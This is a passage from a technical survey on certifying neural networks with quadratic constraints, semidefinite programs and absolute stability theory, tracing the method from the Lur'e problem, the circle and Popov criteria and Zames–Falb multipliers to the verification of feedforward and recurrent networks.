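# Quadratic constraints and the S-procedure for certifying neural networks

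## Neural network verification and the idea of a quadratic constraint

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. The set is usually infinite. It might contain all images that differ from a given photograph by a small amount per pixel, or all positions and speeds that an aircraft might have. Testing cannot cover such a set, so a verifier (a program that attempts the proof) has to work from the network's formula.

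One family of verifiers uses methods from robust control, the branch of control engineering that proves properties of systems with nonlinear or imprecisely known parts. These verifiers rely on quadratic constraints. A quadratic constraint for a function is a quadratic inequality in its input and output that holds for every input-output pair. The verifier replaces each nonlinear piece of the network with such inequalities and looks for a weighted sum of them that proves the desired property. Finding the weights is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that good general-purpose solvers can handle.

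### The verification problem

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, write a network $f$ with $\ell$ hidden layers as

$$x^0 = x, \qquad x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k) \ \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, \ell-1, \qquad f(x) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell .$$

The superscripts are layer indices, not powers. The weight matrices $W^k$ and bias vectors $b^k$ are fixed after training. The function $\phi$ applies the same scalar activation function to each coordinate of its input; common choices are the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, and the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$. A neuron's pre-activation is the number its activation function takes as input. Everything in the recursion except $\phi$ is affine (linear plus a constant), so all the difficulty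 of verification comes from the activations.

The user of a verifier supplies an input set $\mathcal{X}$ and a safe set $\mathcal{S}$ of acceptable outputs. Writing $f(\mathcal{X})$ for the set of all outputs that inputs in $\mathcal{X}$ produce, the claim to prove is

$$f(\mathcal{X}) \subseteq \mathcal{S}.$$

For example, an image classifier may return one score per class and pick the class with the highest score. To show that no small perturbation of an image $x^\star$ changes the answer, we let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all images whose pixels each differ from those of $x^\star$ by at most $\epsilon$, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of all score vectors in which the original class still has the top score. The set $\mathcal{S}$ is a polytope, a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

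The same claim can be stated as a maximization problem. If $\mathcal{S}$ consists of the outputs $y$ with $J(y) \le 0$ for some function $J$, then the claim holds exactly when the largest value $J^\star$ of $J(f(x))$ over $\mathcal{X}$ is at most zero. Gradient ascent on $J(f(x))$ can refute the claim by finding an input with a positive value, but it cannot prove the claim, because the function is not concave and the ascent may stop at a local maximum below $J^\star$.

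### Exact and approximate answers

A ReLU neuron is either active, passing its pre-activation through unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once the mode of every neuron is fixed, the network is an affine function and the check reduces to a linear program, the minimization of a linear function under linear inequalities, which is easy to solve. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a solver enumerating the modes of $n$ neurons may face $2^n$ subproblems. They also prove that finding a violating input is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed violation is quick to check but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time on every instance. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, and it is coNP-hard.

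Verification remains hard even for restricted architectures. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that it is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output number, for any input set that contains an open set. In *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove that for deep networks with only four neurons per layer, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. With $\tanh$, the exact question involves transcendental functions, and they note that even its decidability depends on contested hypotheses. These are worst-case results, however. Katz and colleagues found that their search could often ignore many of the ReLUs, and exact methods remain practical on small networks.

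Two words describe how far to trust a verifier's answer. In Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a verifier may return true, false or unknown. It is sound if the claim really holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the claim holds. Either property is cheap on its own. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and a program that hunts for violations and returns "true" after finding none is complete. (Readers of the literature should watch the phrase "false positive": for Fazlyab and colleagues it means an alarm about a network that is in fact safe, while *FAME* (2026) uses it for a certificate that is wrong.)

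Soundness is normally defined for the network as a function on the real numbers. A computer evaluates the network in floating-point arithmetic, where $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and where the order of a summation can change its result. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that misbehave in deployment even though sound verifiers had certified the real-number model. A certificate for $f$ therefore applies to the recursion above and may not carry over to a particular chip.

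Most verifiers for larger networks are sound but incomplete. They compute an over-approximation, a set $\tilde{\mathcal{Y}}$ that contains $f(\mathcal{X})$ and has a simpler shape, and test whether $\tilde{\mathcal{Y}} \subseteq \mathcal{S}$. If the inclusion holds, every output in $f(\mathcal{X})$ is safe. If it fails, the test is inconclusive, because the part of $\tilde{\mathcal{Y}}$ outside $\mathcal{S}$ may contain no output that the network can produce. In terms of the maximization, the verifier computes an upper bound $\bar{J} \ge J^\star$, and it fails to certify a true claim when $J^\star \le 0 < \bar{J}$. The gap between what a method certifies and what is true is called its conservatism. Verification with quadratic constraints is sound and incomplete in this sense.

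### Replacing activations by inequalities

To over-approximate the network, a verifier replaces the activation functions with some inequalities that they satisfy. The result is no longer a function, because for a given input it allows a range of values at each neuron, including the true one. Anything the verifier can prove about all the allowed values is therefore true of the original network.

Linear relaxation is the version of this idea that uses only linear inequalities. Let a ReLU neuron have pre-activation $x$ and output $y$, and suppose that $l \le x \le u$ with $l < 0 < u$. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces the equation $y = \max(0,x)$ by

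$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

The first two inequalities keep $y$ on or above the graph of the ReLU, and the third keeps it on or below the line joining the graph's end points. Together they describe a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, so this is called the triangle relaxation. The triangle's area is $-lu/2$, so wider bounds on the pre-activation make the relaxation looser. Ehlers obtains initial bounds by interval arithmetic, which propagates the input ranges through the network layer by layer. If $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, the ReLU is linear on $[l,u]$ and needs no relaxation.

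If a triangle replaces each uncertain ReLU and the input set is a polytope, bounding a linear function of the output is a linear program. Faster verifiers such as CROWN keep one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron and substitute these backward from the output to the input. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) put both kinds of method into one framework in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They observe that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph on $[l,u]$, so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU, viewed as a function of its pre-activation alone, can improve on it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes one way around this limit, a relaxation that also takes into account the individual inputs that make up the neuron's pre-activation.

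The triangle relaxation can be loose even for a tiny network. Katz and colleagues use as their running example a network with one input and two hidden neurons whose output always equals its input. The function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has this property. If $x$ ranges over $[-1,1]$, both neurons return 0 at $x = 0$, but each triangle admits any value from 0 to $1/2$ there. The relaxed network can therefore return $1/2$ at an input of 0, so a verifier that relies on the two triangles cannot prove that output and input differ by less than $1/2$, even though they are always equal.

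Quadratic inequalities can follow the graph more closely. The conditions

$$y\,(y-x) = 0, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x$$

hold for the ReLU and for nothing else: the equation forces $y$ to be either 0 or $x$, and the two inequalities select the larger. They need no bounds $l$ and $u$. The catch is that the set they describe is not convex, so a solver cannot optimize over it directly. It has to combine the inequalities into a proof by a rule named the S-procedure, and precision can go missing there even when the description of each neuron is perfect.

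### Quadratic inequalities as matrices

Any quadratic expression in two numbers $x$ and $y$ is a symmetric matrix placed between two copies of the vector $(x, y, 1)$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}
\begin{bmatrix} q_{11} & q_{12} & q_{13} \\ q_{12} & q_{22} & q_{23} \\ q_{13} & q_{23} & q_{33} \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}
= q_{11}x^2 + 2q_{12}xy + q_{22}y^2 + 2q_{13}x + 2q_{23}y + q_{33}.$$

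The final 1 in the vector allows linear and constant terms, so linear inequalities such as $y \ge 0$ can be written in the same form (with $q_{23} = 1/2$ and all other entries zero). For the inequality $y(x-y) \ge 0$, which holds whenever $y$ lies between 0 and $x$, the nonzero entries are $q_{12} = 1/2$ and $q_{22} = -1$. This is the simplest sector bound, a constraint that keeps a function's graph between two lines. When $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of a whole layer, the entries become blocks. Each pre-activation is an affine function of the previous layer, so one can rewrite the constraints of all neurons in terms of one long vector that holds the values of every layer and a 1. Constraints from different parts of the network can then be added as matrices.

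A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, if $z^\top M z \ge 0$ for every vector $z$. It is negative semidefinite, $M \preceq 0$, if the expression is never positive. For a 2×2 matrix the test is short:

$$\begin{bmatrix} a & b \\ b & c \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad a \le 0,\quad c \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad ac \ge b^2 .$$

Suppose now that $y$ is the output of an activation function with input $x$, that the only fact on record about the function is $y(x-y) \ge 0$, and that the goal is the smallest number $\gamma$ for which $y^2 \le \gamma x^2$ always holds. Take the claim in the form $y^2 - \gamma x^2 \le 0$ and add the known fact to its left side, with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$:

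$$y^2 - \gamma x^2 + \lambda\,(xy - y^2) \;=\; \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{bmatrix} -\gamma & \lambda/2 \\ \lambda/2 & 1-\lambda \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix}.$$

The sum has no linear or constant terms, so we can drop the third row and column of the matrix. If the matrix is negative semidefinite, the whole sum is at most zero for all real $x$ and $y$. Wherever the fact holds, the term with $\lambda$ is nonnegative, so the remaining part, $y^2 - \gamma x^2$, must be at most zero, which proves the claim. The weight $\lambda$ is called the multiplier of the constraint.

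The requirement on the matrix is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) because the matrix must be semidefinite and its entries depend affinely on the unknowns $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. Minimizing a linear function of the unknowns, here $\gamma$, subject to LMIs is a semidefinite program (SDP). The 2×2 test gives the conditions $\gamma \ge 0$, $\lambda \ge 1$ and $\gamma(\lambda-1) \ge \lambda^2/4$. The smallest possible $\gamma$ is therefore the minimum of $\lambda^2/(4(\lambda-1))$, which is 1, at $\lambda = 2$. With these values the sum equals $-(x-y)^2$, which is never positive. The bound cannot be improved, because the ReLU returns $y = x$ for positive $x$.

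Larger problems have thousands of unknowns and cannot be solved by hand, but the choices of unknowns that satisfy an LMI still form a convex set, because if two choices satisfy it, so does every choice on the line segment between them. A solver therefore cannot get stuck in a local optimum. The method replaces a hard nonconvex search over inputs with a convex search over multipliers, but the convex search may fail even when the claim is true.

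The certificate in the example holds for every function whose output lies between 0 and its input, including the ReLU and $\tanh$. This generality limits what the constraint $y(x-y) \ge 0$ can prove. For example, the ReLU satisfies $y \ge x$, but $\tanh$ does not, since it returns about 0.76 at an input of 1. Because $\tanh$ still satisfies the constraint, the constraint alone cannot imply $y \ge x$, and a proof that uses this inequality has to add it as a further constraint.

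The example uses the sign conventions of Fazlyab and colleagues, which apply throughout. Known facts about the input set or the activations have the form "expression $\ge 0$", and the property to prove has the form "expression $\le 0$". Multipliers of inequalities are nonnegative, while those of equations may have either sign. A certificate is a choice of multipliers for which the matrix of the facts plus the matrix of the property is $\preceq 0$. Other texts arrange the terms differently. In a later tutorial, *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, the same three authors write the property as "expression $\ge 0$" and put its matrix on the right-hand side of the inequality. Moving that matrix to the left-hand side, which changes its sign, gives the form used here.

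### Networks in a feedback loop

In control engineering the network often acts as a controller, a device that repeatedly measures a physical system and decides how to act on it. The physical system, such as a vehicle or a pendulum, is the plant, and its state is the list of numbers (positions and velocities, for instance) that determine how it will move next. If the plant is linear and time advances in steps, the loop obeys

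$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B f(x_t),$$

where the subscript counts time steps, $f$ is the network, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the plant. Two kinds of question follow. One concerns a single pass through the network: which outputs can $f$ produce from the set $\mathcal{X}$? The other concerns the loop over time, for example which states it can reach within ten steps, or from which initial states it settles at an equilibrium, a state that the loop does not leave. Errors accumulate in the second case, because an over-approximation of the states at one step becomes the input set of the next. Time itself adds difficulty too. With $A = 0$ and $B$ the identity matrix, the loop just applies the network to its own output again and again, and Bournez and colleagues prove that whether such an iteration ever enters a given region is undecidable for ReLU networks of width four. Without a time limit,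 then, no sound verifier can prove every true safety claim about a loop.

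## Absolute stability theory and the early analysis of recurrent networks

Control engineers studied nonlinear feedback loops long before neural networks were used in them. They seldom knew the nonlinear part exactly, such as how a valve sticks or a motor saturates, so they described it by bounds and tried to prove stability for every function within those bounds. Absolute stability theory grew out of these attempts, and most of the quadratic constraints used to verify neural networks come from it.

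### The Lur'e problem

Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues (2021), in *The birth of the global stability theory*, trace the subject to the governors that regulated the speed of steam engines. In 1944 A. I. Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov wrote a whole class of such loops in one form, a linear system with a single nonlinear function in its feedback path. With a minus sign for the feedback, the form is

$$\dot x = Ax - Bw, \qquad y = Cx, \qquad w = \phi(y).$$

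Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, and $y$ and $w$ are single numbers. The engineer knows only that the graph of $\phi$ lies in a sector $[\alpha,\beta]$, between the lines through the origin with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$(\phi(y)-\alpha y)(\beta y-\phi(y)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } y .$$

The Lur'e problem is to prove that the loop returns to $x = 0$ from every initial state, for every $\phi$ in the sector. A loop with this property is absolutely stable.

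The usual proof needs a Lyapunov function, a quantity $V(x)$ that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every motion. It must also grow without limit as $x$ does. Barbashin and Krasovsky, who proved the general theorem in 1952, gave an example without this last property in which some motions never reach the equilibrium. A quadratic form $V(x) = x^\top P x$ with $P$ positive definite has all the required growth. Its rate of change is $2x^\top P(Ax - Bw)$, which depends on the unknown $w$. For the sector $[0,k]$ the known fact is $w(ky-w) \ge 0$, and adding it with the multiplier $2\lambda \ge 0$ gives

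$$2x^\top P(Ax-Bw) + 2\lambda\, w(kCx-w) = \begin{bmatrix} x\\ w\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{bmatrix} A^\top P+PA & \lambda kC^\top - PB\\ \lambda kC - B^\top P & -2\lambda \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x\\ w\end{bmatrix}.$$

If some $P$ and $\lambda$ make this matrix negative definite, $V$ decreases for every $\phi$ in the sector. The method is the same as in the $\gamma$ example above, with "$V$ does not increase" as the property to prove. The argument applies at each instant separately, so $\phi$ may change with time.

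### The circle criterion and Aizerman's conjecture

In the 1960s engineers checked this condition with a plot. The linear part has the transfer function $G(s) = C(sI-A)^{-1}B$, and $G(j\omega)$, where $j^2=-1$, is the complex number by which it multiplies a sinusoid of frequency $\omega$. Over one period of a sinusoidal motion $V$ returns to its starting value, so the first term of the sum averages to zero, and the negativity of the rest requires

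$$\operatorname{Re} G(j\omega) > -1/k \quad \text{for all } \omega .$$

Conversely, if the linear part is stable and the inequality holds at every frequency, a suitable $P$ exists. This is a case of the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, whose first version Yakubovich published in 1962.

The inequality is the circle criterion for the sector $[0,k]$. The criterion is named for the disc that appears when the sector is $[k_1,k_2]$ with $0 < k_1 < k_2$. *On the Nyquist Criterion and the Scaled Relative Graph for SISO systems* (2025) states that the curve $G(j\omega)$ traces in the complex plane must avoid the disc whose diameter runs from $-1/k_1$ to $-1/k_2$ on the real axis, and must encircle it counterclockwise once for each unstable pole of $G$ (each growing mode of the linear part on its own). As $k_1$ shrinks to zero, the disc becomes a half-plane, and the linear part has to be stable by itself.

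A worked loop from Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, shows how much the criterion can miss. The linear part is

$$G(s) = \frac{s^2}{s^3+2s^2+2s+1},$$

and $\phi(y)$ equals $ky$ until it reaches $\pm 1$, where it saturates. The real part of $G(j\omega)$ never falls below about $-0.123$, so the circle criterion proves stability for $k < 8.12$. But with linear feedback $w = \kappa y$ the loop is stable for every $\kappa \ge 0$, which suggests that the limit may come from the method.

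In 1949 M. A. Aizerman asked whether the nonlinear loop must be stable if every constant gain in the sector gives a stable loop. Krasovsky showed in 1952 that it need not be, with a two-dimensional example whose solutions go to infinity. Stability can fail because the nonlinear loop acts like a linear one whose gain changes over time, $w = \kappa(t)\,y$ with $\kappa(t) = \phi(y(t))/y(t)$. The motion dies out under any fixed gain in the sector, but changing the gain at the wrong times can amplify it.

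In 1957, R. E. Kalman conjectured stability under the stronger hypothesis that the slope of $\phi$, and not just the ratio $\phi(y)/y$, stays in the range of stable gains. This conjecture is also false in general. According to *Phase limitations of multipliers at harmonics* (2021), Barabanov proved it for third-order systems, while counterexamples exist at order four. The paper adds a third-order plant with a delay, whose linear loop is stable up to a gain of 2.0931. Simulations with a saturation at gain 2 indicate that the conjecture fails for this plant. In discrete time, counterexamples exist even at order two. *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) gives a systematic way to build periodic motions that refute the conjecture, and each one puts an upper limit on the range of slopes for which absolute stability can be proved.

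### Popov's criterion and Zames–Falb multipliers

Better criteria have to use more facts about $\phi$. Lur'e and Postnikov had already proposed a Lyapunov function with an extra term, a multiple of $\int_0^{y}\phi(s)\,ds$. The rate of change of this integral is $\phi(y)\,\dot y$, provided that $\phi$ does not itself change with time. V. M. Popov's criterion, which he found in 1959 by a different route, makes the same assumption. For a stable linear part and the sector $[0,k]$ it requires a real number $\eta$ such that

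$$\operatorname{Re}\big[(1+j\omega\eta)\,G(j\omega)\big] > -1/k \quad \text{for all } \omega .$$

Popov's criterion reduces to the circle criterion when $\eta = 0$. In the example, Popov's criterion raises the limit only slightly, from 8.12 to 8.90. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that Aizerman doubted Popov's result and asked a young colleague, E. N. Rosenwasser, to find the gap in the proof, but Rosenwasser confirmed the result.

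Zames and Falb used the slope of $\phi$. Suppose that $\phi$ is nondecreasing, and let $F$ be its antiderivative, which is then convex. Convexity gives $\phi(y(t))\,(y(t)-y(t-\tau)) \ge F(y(t)) - F(y(t-\tau))$ for any time shift $\tau$. A shift does not alter an integral over all time, so for signals of finite energy the right-hand side integrates to zero:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(y(t))\,\big(y(t)-y(t-\tau)\big)\,dt \;\ge\; 0 .$$

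If $\phi$ is also odd, $F$ is even and the inequality holds with a plus sign as well. We can now average over shifts with any weight function $h$ for which $\int |h(\tau)|\,d\tau \le 1$, and obtain

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(t)\left(y(t)+\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} h(\tau)\,y(t-\tau)\,d\tau\right)dt \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The factor $1+H(j\omega)$, where $H$ is the Fourier transform of $h$, is a Zames–Falb multiplier. A number has become a function of frequency, and the search has far more freedom. An upper limit $k$ on the slope enters by replacing $y$ with $y - w/k$, since $w$ also never decreases as that quantity grows. The resulting test for a stable linear part is

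$$\operatorname{Re}\big[(1+H(j\omega))\,(G(j\omega)+1/k)\big] > 0 \quad \text{for all } \omega .$$

For the saturation loop take $h(\tau) = -e^{\tau}$ for $\tau < 0$ and zero otherwise, which is the choice of Megretski and Rantzer up to a reversal of time. Then $H(j\omega) = -1/(1-j\omega)$, and the left-hand side works out to

$$\frac{\omega^4}{1+\omega^6} + \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{\omega^2}{1+\omega^2}.$$

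This is positive at every frequency except $\omega = 0$, and shrinking $h$ slightly makes it positive there too. The loop is therefore stable for all $k$, and both earlier limits were conservative. Since $h$ is never positive, the proof does not need $\phi$ to be odd, which matters for functions like the ReLU. In a network, two neurons with the same activation function can take the place of the two instants, which is the idea behind multipliers for repeated nonlinearities.

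### Integral quadratic constraints

Each of these criteria rests on an inequality that is quadratic in the signals. Yakubovich used such inequalities explicitly in the 1970s, calling them integral quadratic constraints, and combined several of them with the S-procedure. Megretski and Rantzer turned them into a general method in the 1995 report and its 1997 journal version.

Let $\Delta$ be the difficult part of a loop, such as a nonlinearity, a delay or an uncertain parameter. It takes an input signal $v$ to an output signal $\Delta(v)$; hats denote Fourier transforms. Choose a Hermitian matrix $\Pi(j\omega)$ for each frequency (a complex matrix equal to its own conjugate transpose). Then $\Delta$ satisfies the integral quadratic constraint (IQC) defined by $\Pi$ if

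$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \begin{bmatrix} \hat v(j\omega)\\ \widehat{\Delta(v)}(j\omega)\end{bmatrix}^{*} \Pi(j\omega) \begin{bmatrix} \hat v(j\omega)\\ \widehat{\Delta(v)}(j\omega)\end{bmatrix} d\omega \;\ge\; 0$$

for every $v$ of finite energy, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. A function in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ satisfies the IQC with the constant matrix

$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} -2\alpha\beta & \alpha+\beta\\ \alpha+\beta & -2\end{bmatrix},$$

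which is twice the sector inequality, integrated over time. The Zames–Falb inequality gives a $\Pi$ that varies with frequency.

The stability theorem concerns the loop $v = Gu + f$, $u = \Delta(v) + e$, where $G$ is linear and stable, $\Delta$ is bounded, and $e$ and $f$ are disturbances. It has three conditions. For every $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the loop with $\tau\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$ must have a unique solution that depends only on past and present disturbances. For the same values of $\tau$, $\tau\Delta$ must satisfy the IQC defined by $\Pi$. And for some $\epsilon > 0$,

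$$\begin{bmatrix} G(j\omega)\\ I\end{bmatrix}^{*} \Pi(j\omega) \begin{bmatrix} G(j\omega)\\ I\end{bmatrix} \preceq -\epsilon I \quad \text{for all } \omega .$$

The loop is then stable, meaning that the energy of $u$ and $v$ is at most a constant times the energy of $e$ and $f$. The proof starts at $\tau = 0$, where there is no feedback and the loop is stable. The IQC and the matrix inequality give the same constant for every $\tau$, so the proof can extend stability to $\tau = 1$ in steps of fixed size.

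Several IQCs for $\Delta$ can be added with nonnegative weights, and the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma turns the search for the weights into an LMI. Megretski and Rantzer also remark that if no weights prove stability, some bounded operator satisfies all the listed IQCs and still destabilizes the loop. For constraints on whole signals, any conservatism therefore comes from the choice of IQCs and not from the weighted sum. This is not guaranteed in general for quadratic inequalities in finitely many variables.

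The theorem also treats time more flexibly than the Lyapunov argument. A sector inequality holds at each instant, but a Zames–Falb inequality may hold only when integrated over all time, and the $h$ used above compares $w(t)$ with later values of $y$. Seiler, Packard and Balas point out in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* that the theorem still gives bounds over every finite horizon.

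### Recurrent networks as Lur'e systems

A recurrent neural network feeds the outputs of its neurons back to them as inputs. The continuous-time model that Hopfield made popular is

$$\dot x = -Dx + W g(x) + b ,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive decay rates, $W$ holds the connection weights and $g$ applies a nondecreasing activation to each coordinate. Let $x^\star$ be an equilibrium and $z = x - x^\star$. Then

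$$\dot z = -Dz + W\psi(z), \qquad \psi_i(z_i) = g_i(x_i^\star+z_i) - g_i(x_i^\star).$$

If the slopes of $g_i$ lie between 0 and $k$, then $\psi_i$ lies in the sector $[0,k]$. The network is then a Lur'e system with one nonlinearity per neuron.

The best-known early results assume symmetric weights. Cohen and Grossberg (1983) and Hopfield (1984) found energy functions that decrease as such a network runs. For $D = I$ the energy is

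$$E(x) = -\tfrac12\, g(x)^\top W g(x) - b^\top g(x) + \sum_i \int_0^{x_i} s\,g_i'(s)\,ds .$$

When $W = W^\top$, the derivative of $E$ with respect to $x_i$ is $-g_i'(x_i)\,\dot x_i$, so $\dot E = -\sum_i g_i'(x_i)\,\dot x_i^2 \le 0$ along every trajectory. A network with bounded, strictly increasing activations must therefore approach its set of equilibria and cannot oscillate forever. Cohen and Grossberg allow more general decay terms and a state-dependent speed for each neuron. Integration by parts turns the last term of $E$ into $x_i g_i(x_i) - \int_0^{x_i} g_i(s)\,ds$, which contains the integral that Lur'e and Postnikov used. The result does not determine which equilibrium the network reaches, and Hopfield wanted several equilibria, each one a stored memory.

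A network that solves an optimization problem should have only one resting point. Forti and Tesi (1995), in *New conditions for global stability of neural networks*, give conditions under which an equilibrium exists, is unique and attracts every motion. They do not need symmetric weights, and they admit all continuous nondecreasing activations, including unbounded ones. Their conditions rely on diagonal stability: in the notation above, there must be a diagonal matrix $P$ with positive entries $p_i$ such that

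$$PW + W^\top P \prec 0 ,$$

where $\prec 0$ means negative definite. The sufficiency for convergence is easy to check with the Lur'e–Postnikov function $V = 2\sum_i p_i \int_0^{z_i}\psi_i(s)\,ds$, whose rate of change is

$$\dot V = -2\sum_i p_i d_i\, z_i\psi_i(z_i) + \psi(z)^\top (PW+W^\top P)\,\psi(z),$$

where the $d_i$ are the decay rates. Neither term is ever positive; a small multiple of $z^\top z$ added to $V$ takes care of growth and of points where $\psi(z) = 0$. For symmetric $W$ the condition amounts to $W \prec 0$, which no network with several stored memories can satisfy.

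If the slopes are at most $k$, then $z_i\psi_i \ge \psi_i^2/k$, and this condition can be weakened to $PW + W^\top P \prec 2PD/k$. *An additive diagonal-stability condition for absolute exponential stability* uses a related weakening of diagonal stability and shows that it is both necessary and sufficient for two neurons. Forti and Tesi applied their results to circuits that solve linear and quadratic programs, and proved convergence even when the amplifiers that enforce the constraints have their own dynamics.

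### Discrete time, several layers and learning

Digital implementations update in steps, and a step may pass through several layers. Suykens and Vandewalle (1995), in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, call such a network an NLq system, a chain of alternating linear maps and sector-bounded nonlinearities whose output becomes the next state. One family of their criteria uses diagonal scaling. In its simplest form, for activations with $|\phi(v)| \le |v|$ and no biases, it asks for positive diagonal matrices $D_1, \dots, D_q$ such that

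$$W_i^\top D_{i+1} W_i \prec D_i \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,q, \qquad D_{q+1} = D_1 .$$

Each layer then shrinks its input in a weighted norm, and after $q$ layers the state is smaller in the same norm used at the start. Whether the matrices exist can be checked by solving an LMI. Other criteria in the theory use diagonal dominance or the condition numbers of certain matrices.

Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, add such a condition as a constraint during training. In their example, a network learns to model an internally stable system from noisy measurements. Without the constraint, the trained model may oscillate permanently, which the real system does not do.

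Barabanov and Prokhorov (2002) brought the analysis of trained discrete-time networks back to absolute stability theory. They took the weights as fixed, allowed nonzero biases by shifting the state to the equilibrium, and used LMIs to test for global exponential stability. For the one-layer network $x_{t+1} = \phi(Wx_t+b)$ with slopes in $[0,1]$ and a known equilibrium, a basic condition of this type is

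$$\begin{bmatrix} -P & W^\top\Lambda\\ \Lambda W & P-2\Lambda\end{bmatrix} \prec 0, \qquad P \succ 0,\quad \Lambda \ \text{diagonal and nonnegative.}$$

The matrix in the LMI is built from the Lyapunov function $V(z) = z^\top P z$ and one sector inequality per neuron, with the multipliers on the diagonal of $\Lambda$. Setting $P = \Lambda$ reduces the LMI to the one-layer scaling condition $W^\top\Lambda W \prec \Lambda$, so the LMI certifies every network that the scaling condition does, and possibly others.

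Stability is harder to analyze when the weights change while the network runs, because the network is then a time-varying system. Steil and Ritter (1999), in *Maximisation of stability ranges for recurrent neural networks subject to on-line adaptation*, start from Popov's theorem and use LMIs to find the widest ranges within which the weights can vary while the network remains stable.

*A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (Kretchmar, 2000) puts a learning network inside a control loop. Reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and error, and some of the trials may destabilize the plant. The dissertation is part of a Colorado State University project in which the network works in parallel with a conventional controller, as Anderson, Young and colleagues describe in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*. One IQC covers the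 $\tanh$ activations and another covers the changing weights. The algorithm alternates between computing a box around the current weights within which the loop provably stays stable and letting learning move the weights inside that box. The guarantee holds for the mathematical model of the plant and whatever uncertainty the engineer has allowed for. Kretchmar's case studies include a mass on a spring, a distillation column and a heating system. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Anderson, Young and colleagues, 2007) applies the approach to recurrent networks.

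### From time steps to layers

Around 2019, researchers began applying the same inequalities to a single pass through a feedforward network. The recursion $x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k)$ has the form of a discrete-time recurrent network that runs for $\ell$ steps, with the layer index as time and different weights at each step. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) name two early uses besides the analysis of feedback loops: enclosing the possible outputs from a given input set, and bounding the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can scale the distance between two inputs.

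To separate the nonlinear part from the linear part, Yin and colleagues stack the pre-activations of all layers into one vector $v$ and the corresponding outputs into another vector $w$. The network becomes

$$v = N_x x + N_w w + N_b, \qquad w = \phi(v),$$

with matrices that contain only weights and biases. This is again a linear system joined to a sector-bounded nonlinearity, but $N_w$ links each layer only to the one before it, so the loop never closes. Stability is no longer the question. An inequality that describes the input set replaces the initial state, and an inequality on the outputs replaces the decrease of $V$. The change has a computational price. In a recurrent network one LMI, with a row for each state and each neuron, covers all future time because the weights repeat. In a feedforward network every layer has its own weights, and the matrix grows with the total number of neurons.

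## Quadratic constraints on a single activation function

For a neuron with activation function $\phi$, pre-activation $x$ and output $y$, a quadratic constraint is an inequality $(x,y,1)\,Q\,(x,y,1)^\top \ge 0$ that holds whenever $y = \phi(x)$. It usually also holds at some points $(x,y)$ that are not on the graph of $\phi$. A certificate has to cover these extra points too, which causes the loss of precision at a single neuron.

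### Sectors and offset sectors

A function in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ satisfies $\alpha x \le y \le \beta x$ for positive $x$ and the reversed inequalities for negative $x$. Neither linear inequality holds on both sides of zero. Their product does, because both factors change sign together:

$$(y-\alpha x)(\beta x-y) = \begin{bmatrix} x\\ y\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{bmatrix} -\alpha\beta & \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2} & 0\\ \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2} & -1 & 0\\ 0&0&0\end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x\\ y\\ 1\end{bmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

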